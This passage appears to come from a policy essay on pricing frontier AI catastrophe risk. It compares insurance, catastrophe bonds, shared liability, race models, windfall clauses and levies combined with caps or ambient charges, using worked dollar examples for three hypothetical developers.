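If A, B and C each needed $100 billion of cover, premiums that just matched expected losses would be $200 million, $400 million and $600 million a year. If every risk rose by 0.4 percentage points, total premiums would have to double from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion. An insurer that knew only how the three developers ranked by risk would keep charging $1.2 billion and lose money on average. Because premiums have to cover losses, insurers have a reason to track absolute risk that those setting a relative levy don't have.

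This effect may be slow. Even at the higher risks, there is about a 78% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and during that time the cheapest insurer would look like the best-run one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers. Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs that effect.

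Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring developers to carry insurance only for catastrophes. The requirement would encourage the major developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut, but it would still be using other people's estimates of a risk with no history.

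Insurance cover would also be small compared with the possible harm. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion. Even with $100 billion of cover against a $1 trillion catastrophe, A's premium would reflect only a tenth of the expected harm.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors collect a high rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI, with each developer paying a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent safety index. If investors expected to lose 2% of their money a year, they might demand annual interest of 10% to 14%. Five laboratories paying about $10 million each a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.01% of a $5 trillion harm. The article calls this a starting point and says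 the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The surcharge could depend on a developer's absolute risk or on its rank among developers. If assessors graded developers against current best practice, all five could keep their scores while building more dangerous systems. Investors would then have to notice the added danger and demand a higher base rate. With their own money at stake, they would have good reason to look for it, but they would rely on much the same tests as everyone else.

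Weil opposes the approach the United States took with nuclear power in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped operators' liability and required them to insure up to the cap. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI system of any capability, so developers should bear the largest risks. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) favor different rules for different kinds of AI harm and discuss how available insurance should inform how much liability is reasonable.

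### Making rivals cover the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, modeled on the state funds through which American insurers cover one another's failures. The other frontier firms would have to pay whatever the responsible firm can't. If firms A, B and C were each worth $800 billion, together they could pay 48% of a $5 trillion harm, while one alone could pay 16%.

Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is. Suppose a catastrophe costs $1.4 trillion. If C causes it, C pays $800 billion, and A and B split the remaining $600 billion. B's risk is twice A's, so B pays $400 billion and A pays $200 billion. If B causes it instead, A pays $150 billion and C pays $450 billion. The table shows what A expects to pay each year for its rivals' catastrophes.

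| Situation | A's expected payment for B and C |
|---|---|
| Year one | $1.8 billion |
| Every risk doubles | $3.6 billion |
| A shares a technique that cuts B's and C's risks by 0.1 points each | about $1.7 billion |
| The same, if the technique doesn't change the firms' shares | $1.45 billion |

Liability is shared according to relative risk, but each firm's expected payment also depends on total risk. When every risk doubles, A's share stays the same and its expected payment doubles. **Each firm therefore has a financial stake in the total**, as it would under an ambient charge. Sharing the technique would cost A $1 billion under the relative levy, but under liability it saves A money.

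A saves much less by helping its rivals if shares of the bill follow risk, because its help makes B and C look safer and leaves A with a larger share. Friedman suggests approximating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue, which a safety technique wouldn't change. That preserves A's reason to help its rivals, but A's share would then depend on its size and not on how careful it is. A would still have a reason to be careful, since it pays first for its own catastrophes.

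Each firm could also leave the policing to the others. Suppose an audit program would cut C's risk by 0.2 points and cost $1 billion. With the original shares, it would save A $400 million and B $800 million. They should pay for it together, since their combined savings exceed the cost, but neither would save enough to pay for it alone, and each might wait for the other. With more firms, each would save less and have more reason to wait.

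C might take more risks if its rivals shared the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until C has run out of money, so C saves nothing by having them as backup. But a firm with valuable safety research could then go bankrupt and sell its systems to someone less careful. If rivals instead started paying earlier, such as after C had paid $400 billion, C would stay solvent, but the most it could lose would be halved unless it had to repay them later.

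Friedman wants firms to cooperate on audits and safety standards, and would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. Unlike the relative levy, the scheme would reward firms for becoming safer together. But firms that meet to set safety standards could also agree on prices, or on standards that new competitors couldn't afford. They would also share an interest in fighting any finding that AI caused a disaster, because all of them might have to pay if one lost the case.

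### What liability would take to stop a race

Even a firm that could pay might accept the liability if the prize for winning the race were large enough. Tan calculates how much liability would deter a firm in the model where a shared catastrophe cancels out when each player compares deploying first with waiting.

As before, q is the probability that the system is safe, W the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deployment. Let F be an extra payment that only the deployer makes if the system proves unsafe. Because the other player doesn't pay F, it doesn't cancel, and the first player gains from deploying only if

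qW − (1 − q)F − I > 0

A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and deploy only if

qW − 2(1 − q)D − I > 0

The two conditions are the same when F = 2D, that is, when liability is twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player. A private developer then makes the same choice as the planner, whatever the prize is worth.

The earlier example assumed a 50% chance of safety, a $10 trillion prize and a catastrophe costing each player $20 trillion. Full liability (2D) would then be $40 trillion. Liability of $9.8 trillion would be enough to stop deployment, but that is still about twelve times the value of an $800 billion firm. Tan accepts that full liability is out of reach for the worst catastrophes. Partial liability still raises the prize needed to justify deployment.

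Tan would collect the money in advance. A developer would deposit it with an independent custodian and forfeit it for deploying a system without a safety certificate, whether or not the system caused harm. This solves the problem of collecting after an extinction, but it turns the scheme into a licensing rule with a very large fine. The scheme then depends on whether the certifiers can recognize a dangerous system.

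Sharing the prize works from the other side. If the loser receives a share S of the winnings, the gain from going first shrinks, and Tan finds that the race stops being too fast when S reaches

(1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

With the same numbers and a deployment cost of $0.1 trillion, the required share is about 49.8%, almost an even split. If a catastrophe cost each player only $0.1 trillion, 25% would be enough. Tan recommends using both measures, since liability alone leaves the winner with everything.

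*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to study a version in which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If firms consider a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 in the model's units chooses a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. The leader chooses 45% if all firms pledge half the prize to good causes and consider the prize going to those causes only 20% as bad as a disaster.

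Firms in this model gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, which is encouraging. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up an advantage by signing first. But a winner that earns such profits might be powerful enough to keep them despite the clause.

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race by itself, because the winner would still take everything. This is compatible with Weil's argument, in which near misses change behavior through the damages that follow them. But if the prize is large enough, developers may decide that winning is worth paying even those damages.

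### Several models, one disaster

Under all these schemes, a court must decide who caused the harm. Suppose an attacker plans a biological attack with A's model and solves the laboratory problems with C's. Weil explained on AXRP that in most American states, victims could collect the whole sum from either company, which could then sue the other for its share. In other states, each company pays only its own share, so if C is bankrupt, the victims can't collect C's share.

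The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. If either model alone would have been enough, A and C can each argue that the attacker would have succeeded with the other's model. Applied strictly, the test would let both escape liability, and the argument would become easier to make as the number of dangerous models grew.

Courts have relaxed the test before. Ramakrishnan points to a 1980 California case about DES, a drug whose victims couldn't tell which company had made the pills they took. The court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. For AI, that rule could make the wrong company pay. Suppose A has half the market and strong safeguards, while C has a tenth of the market and weak safeguards. For a $100 billion harm, A would pay $50 billion and C $10 billion, even though C's model may be more likely to have caused it.

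Judges also tend to demand less proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could weaken this useful tendency, because carelessness would no longer be part of the case. Both strict liability and negligence can reward a developer for making its model hard to trace. A company that runs its own chatbot keeps records of what users ask, while one that lets people download its model may have none. But under negligence, the decision to offer a model for download, which is riskier, could itself count against the company.

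Some causes of harm are too indirect for any court to assign liability. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which pushes OpenAI to hurry and release something dangerous. Meta wouldn't be liable for the result. Similarly, a developer that speeds up and leads its rivals to cut their safety testing pays for the catastrophes its own systems cause, but not for the risk it adds at other companies.

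## Can a relative reward be combined with a limit on the total?

A levy based on how each developer's risk compares with the peer average rewards the safer developer but does not respond to a rise in risk that all developers share. A government could keep the reward and also make the payments depend on total risk. It could hold the benchmark constant; charge for all risk and return the money on some other basis; charge every developer for the industry's total risk; or combine the levy with a cap on total risk.

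The examples below use the same three developers and rate of $10 billion per percentage point. The developers' risks start at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, then each rises by 0.4 points. Total risk, treated as the sum of the three, doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%.

### A benchmark that stays put or falls

Suppose the government fixes the benchmark at 0.4%, the average in year one. In that year, A receives $2 billion and C pays $2 billion, as under the plain relative levy. After the common rise, A pays $2 billion, B $4 billion and C $6 billion. Together they pay $12 billion, which equals the extra expected harm. A also no longer has a reason to keep safety techniques from its rivals, because their risks don't affect its payment.

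The government could also lower the benchmark every year. If it fell from 0.4% to 0.3% in year two, each developer would owe another $1 billion. But another percentage point of risk would still cost $10 billion, so a developer that stayed in business would have no new reason to be careful. The lower benchmark mainly makes it more expensive to enter or remain in the industry. It also limits the cost of rebates. If all three developers halved their risks and the benchmark were still 0.4%, the government would owe them $6 billion.

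A falling benchmark has more effect where firms trade credits, because it makes the credits scarcer. Australia gives each large industrial facility a baseline for its emissions. The country's Clean Energy Regulator (2026) reports that the combined baselines fell by 7.3% in 2024–25, to 126.2 million tonnes. The facilities' own emissions fell by only 2.3%, to 132.8 million tonnes, and they used carbon credits to bring the net figure down to 120.3 million. Some of the fall may reflect a drop in the number of facilities in the scheme, from 219 to 208. ICAP, an international partnership on carbon markets, notes that the baselines "do not represent an absolute cap."

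The main weakness of a fixed benchmark is that it requires the regulator to know each developer's actual level of risk. Suppose a new assessment method adds 0.4 points to every estimate while the true risks stay the same. The developers would owe $12 billion for a rise that never happened, whereas the relative levy would not change. Developers would also have a shared interest in lobbying for a looser benchmark, since each 0.1 point would save the three of them $3 billion a year together.

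A government can make the charge look smaller by measuring each developer against the risk it would have posed without the policy. In Heimvik's model, a charge on remaining emissions and a refund for avoided emissions together create the same incentive as a full tax. Suppose total risk would be 2.4% without a policy and the target is 1.2%. If developers meet the target, a charge of $5 billion per percentage point of remaining risk raises $6 billion, exactly enough to refund $5 billion for each point avoided. Each additional point of risk costs a developer $10 billion, half in charges and half in lost refunds. If nobody cuts any risk, the developers pay $12 billion and get nothing back. But each developer would gain by exaggerating the risk it would have posed without the policy.

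### Returning the money in equal shares

An absolute charge at the same rate collects $2 billion from A, $4 billion from B and $6 billion from C in year one. If the government divides the $12 billion equally, each developer gets $4 billion back. A ends up $2 billion ahead, B breaks even and C is $2 billion behind. After the common rise, the charge collects $24 billion, each developer gets $8 billion back, and the net payments are the same as before:

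t × own risk − t × average risk = t × (own risk − average risk)

**An absolute charge that developers get back in equal shares is the levy against the peer average under another name.**

With only three AI developers, equal refunds weaken the incentive to reduce risk. If C adds a point of risk, it pays $10 billion more but gets a third of that back. Economists often treat equal refunds as harmless because they assume many small firms. In the model by Böhringer and colleagues, each firm is too small to affect total revenue, so it takes its refund as given. Fischer finds a related problem with two large firms, which produce and emit more when refunds are based on market share than they would with a fixed rebate.

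The government could fix each refund at $4 billion in advance, regardless of how much the charge raised. The net payments would then match those under a fixed benchmark of 0.4%. Alternatively, it could give the money to households or spend it on safety research. Without refunds, the developers would pay $12 billion in year one and $24 billion after the common rise, so a research budget funded this way would grow with the danger. Independent researchers would be better recipients than the developers, who might use the grants to pay for safety work they would have funded anyway.

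Faivre and Cen suggest spending some AI tax revenue on oversight, since governments lack money for it and struggle to compete with companies for experts. They also point out that the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other rules need more votes.

The main weakness of this design is that all three developers pay the charge every year, which gives the whole industry a reason to oppose it. Like any absolute charge, it also doesn't cap the total risk.

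### Charging everyone for the total

An ambient charge makes every polluter pay according to the pollution of the whole group. The economist Kathleen Segerson designed one for farm runoff, where inspectors can test the water in a stream but can't easily measure what comes off each field. In the scheme from Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which became a journal article in 1988, the main part of each polluter's payment corresponds to

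each developer's payment = t × (total risk − target)

When the result is negative, the regulator pays a subsidy, and it can add a fixed fine whenever the total exceeds the target. The AI example uses a simpler version without the subsidy or the fixed fine. With a target of 1.2%, nobody pays in year one. After the common rise in risk, each developer pays $12 billion, for a total of $36 billion, which is three times the extra expected harm.

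If C adds 0.1 points when the total is at or above the target, its own bill rises by $1 billion, just as it would under an absolute charge. A's and B's bills also rise by $1 billion each, without reducing C's. If the three developers split a single bill instead, as they partly would under shared residual liability, C would pay only a third of the cost of its decision and could leave the safety work to others. Segerson avoids this by charging each polluter the full amount, so total payments can exceed total harm.

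The ambient charge also rewards cooperation. If total risk is well above the target and A shares a technique that cuts B's and C's risks by 0.1 points each, A saves $2 billion. Under a levy on risk relative to the average of all three, sharing the technique would cost A about $0.67 billion.

Laboratory experiments largely support the theory. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), players kept emissions close to the best level for society when they couldn't communicate, but cut them well below that level when they could. *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) also found that communication led players to cut too much under charges and subsidies that varied with pollution, although it improved results under fixed fines. *Group Incentives for Environmental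 Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022), a review, concludes that charges proportional to pollution tend to work better than fixed fines. Most of the players were students, but tests with farmers and other resource users gave broadly similar results.

Developers may choose differently if they can talk to one another. Suppose each of three developers could earn $5 billion by adding 0.4 points of risk, which would raise its own charge by $4 billion. Acting alone, each goes ahead. But when all three do, each owes $12 billion more and ends up $7 billion worse off. If they can talk, they will agree to hold back. Society loses from that agreement if the $15 billion of total profit reflects real benefits, because the extra expected harm is only $12 billion. It gains if most of the profit is business that the developers take from one another. Under the relative levy, by contrast,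 developers gain by agreeing to do less safety work.

The ambient charge doesn't reward the safer developer. If A stayed at 0.2% while B and C each added 0.4 points, A would still owe $8 billion. Segerson acknowledged that a simple version can't compensate polluters who cut pollution by more than their share, and suggested setting different rates for different polluters.

A government could instead combine an ambient charge of $6 billion per point with a levy against the peer average at the same rate. In year one, A would receive $1.2 billion and C would pay $1.2 billion. After the common rise, A would pay $6 billion, B $7.2 billion and C $8.4 billion. At or above the target, one more point would cost a developer $6 billion under the ambient charge and $4 billion under the levy, for the intended total of $10 billion.

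The more serious weakness is that nobody can measure total AI risk directly. An ambient charge suits water pollution because inspectors can measure the total more easily than each farm's contribution. With AI, assessors would probably have to estimate each developer's risk and add up the results, and a regulator could then charge each developer for its own risk instead. The regulator could base the charge on the number of serious incidents across the industry, but that would give every developer a reason to report fewer of them.

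Measurement also matters for schemes that adjust the rate until the total meets a target. In laboratory tests by Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), a simple adjustment rule met the pollution standard on average. Ermoliev, Klaassen and Nentjes prove in *Adaptive Cost-Effective Ambient Charges under Incomplete Information* that regulators can find suitable charges this way without knowing firms' costs in advance. A water regulator can measure pollution again after every adjustment, but an AI regulator could only estimate risk again, probably for a new generation of systems.

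### A reward beneath a cap

If the peer levy operates under a 1.2% cap on total risk, the year-one payments stay the same. The regulator would have to block any training or release that took the total above 1.2%, which would prevent the common rise. Of the four designs, only this one limits total risk, though the limit is only as reliable as the assessors' estimates.

The levy's effect depends on whether developers can trade their shares of the cap. Without trading, the cap alone gives each developer little reason to reduce its risk below its share, so the levy adds an incentive to do so. If trading is allowed, an extra cut by A frees an allowance that C can buy, and total risk stays at 1.2%. The levy then changes which developers do the safety work without lowering total risk, unless the government withdraws the spare allowances.

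Leaving the cap undivided could speed up the race. Segerson's review describes fisheries where all boats share a quota, such as the limit on how many sea turtles Hawaii's swordfish fleet may accidentally catch. Once a fleet reaches its limit, the regulator typically closes the fishery for the rest of the season. The closure hurts careful boats as well as careless ones, and a shared quota can lead boats to race to use it before others do. AI developers sharing an annual risk limit might similarly rush to start their most dangerous projects at the start of the year.

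A government unwilling to block anyone's work could close the rebate pool when total risk passes a set limit. If it stopped A's rebate but left C's fee unchanged, the common rise in risk would cost A $2 billion and the other two nothing extra. If it also canceled the fees, C could save $2 billion by pushing total risk over the limit.

A better design would be an absolute charge with equal refunds, all of which stop once total risk exceeds 1.2%. Below the limit, this is the same as the peer levy. Above it, developers pay the full charge, so after the common rise A owes $6 billion, B $8 billion and C $10 billion. Segerson and Wu (2006) study a related policy in which the government threatens to impose an ambient tax, and their results also hold if the threat is a cut in subsidies. Norway uses a similar threat for nitrogen oxides. According to Heimvik, firms that meet their obligations to the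 industry's refund scheme are exempt from the government's tax, while those that don't must pay it without a refund.

The weakness is that total risk might get stuck above the limit. Suppose again that each developer could earn $5 billion by adding 0.4 points. If the other two hold back, a developer that goes ahead ends the refunds and pays $8 billion more, so it holds back too. But if the other two have already gone ahead, the refunds are gone and going ahead costs only $4 billion, so it goes ahead as well. Both outcomes are therefore stable. If all three go ahead, total risk is 2.4% and each developer is $3 billion worse off than if they had all held back.

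The table gives annual payments in billions of dollars. Its last column lists what the regulator has to estimate to calculate the payments.

| Design | Who pays in year one | Who pays after the common rise | Does anything stop the total at 2.4%? | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain relative levy | C pays 2, A receives 2 | C pays 2, A receives 2 | No | Distance between developers |
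| Benchmark fixed at 0.4% | C pays 2, A receives 2 | A pays 2, B 4, C 6 | No, but more risk costs more | Each developer's own risk |
| Absolute charge, equal refunds | C pays 2, A receives 2 | C pays 2, A receives 2 | No | Distance between developers |
| Absolute charge, money spent on research | A pays 2, B 4, C 6 | A pays 6, B 8, C 10 | No, but more risk costs more | Each developer's own risk |
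| Ambient charge above 1.2% | Nobody | Each pays 12 | No, but developers gain by holding back together | Total risk |
| Cap of 1.2% with a peer levy | C pays 2, A receives 2 | The cap forbids the rise | Yes, if the regulator enforces it | Total risk, own risk and distance |
| Refunds that stop above 1.2% | C pays 2, A receives 2 | A pays 6, B 8, C 10 | No, but crossing the limit is expensive | Total risk and distance; own risk above the limit |

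### Charging newcomers

Refunds can attract developers that add to total risk. For example, the fourth developer, with a risk of 0.39%, would receive $100 million a year under the plain relative levy. Heimvik notes that refund schemes could attract too many firms and points to an entry-license tax as the remedy.

In this example, the right license would cost $4 billion a year, which is the rate multiplied by the existing developers' average risk. After its $100 million rebate, the newcomer would pay $3.9 billion, equal to the harm it added. A small laboratory with a risk of 0.05% would get a $3.5 billion rebate and pay a net $0.5 billion, so the levy would no longer pay laboratories just for being small. *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* also supports license fees, finding that where firms can enter freely, a license fee plus a tax below the full harm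 can be better for society than a single tax set above that harm.

Requiring only newcomers to buy a license would protect A, B and C from competition without making them any safer. If all three had to buy the $4 billion license too, their net payments would be $2 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion, the same as under the absolute charge. The price would also have to follow the average, reaching $8 billion after the common rise, so a regulator that knew only how far apart developers were couldn't set it.

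### What can a regulator do with only a ranking?

A ranking prize is the only relative reward that can be awarded from the order of developers alone. Every design in the table also needs measurements of the distances between developers, their own risks or the total risk. Setting the right rate takes further information, which Segerson's original paper lists as the harm from pollution, the cost of reducing it, and the effect of each polluter's efforts on the total.

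Estimates of the risk each developer creates may become usable for some dangers before others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes breaking misuse risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, into scenarios. Assessors would estimate the harm in each scenario without AI, then use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much harm AI adds. The proposal treats automated AI research separately. A fixed benchmark might therefore be practical for misuse sooner than for an AI system escaping control.

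In the meantime, a government could combine a ranking prize with a limit on something it can count. In Gan's model, a common rule on the share of computing power that labs spend on capability research slows the race, and inspectors could enforce such a rule without estimating anyone's risk. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service similarly concludes that, for farm pollution, incentives based on what farmers use and how they farm are generally better than incentives based on measured pollution. The prize would still let A's risk rise almost to B's, but all the developers would be moving more slowly. The rule wouldn't cap total risk, since new developers could still enter.

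### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of a relative levy can reply that a government unable to agree on a cap should start with what it can pass. The levy takes no money from the industry as a whole and can work with rougher estimates than a cap can. Gan notes that the White House accord already says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and a levy could add a financial reward for doing well in the audits that the companies have promised. After a few years, the government would have assessors, records and legal powers that a cap would also need.

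However, the levy may reduce the pressure for a cap. A would have $2 billion a year to defend, and could advertise itself as the government's safest developer even after its own risk had tripled. Sweden still hadn't replaced its refunded charge with a plain tax after three decades. A weak levy could also remove the useful threat of stricter rules. Segerson's review finds that some firms reduce pollution to keep regulators from imposing such rules on their industry, even when other firms do nothing. AI developers would have less reason to reduce their risk in this way if they believed that no stricter rules would follow the levy.

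The argument for a first step is stronger if the same law includes the second. For example, the law could have the benchmark follow the peer average for three years and then stay at its year-three level. But this would give developers a reason to be less safe in year three. If C added 0.1 points of risk that year, it would pay about $0.67 billion more under the levy, but the higher benchmark would save it about $0.33 billion in every later year. C would recover the extra payment in two years, and A and B would each save the same amount every year without paying anything extra. Lawmakers could avoid this by freezing the benchmark at an average that assessors had measured before anyone proposed the freeze.
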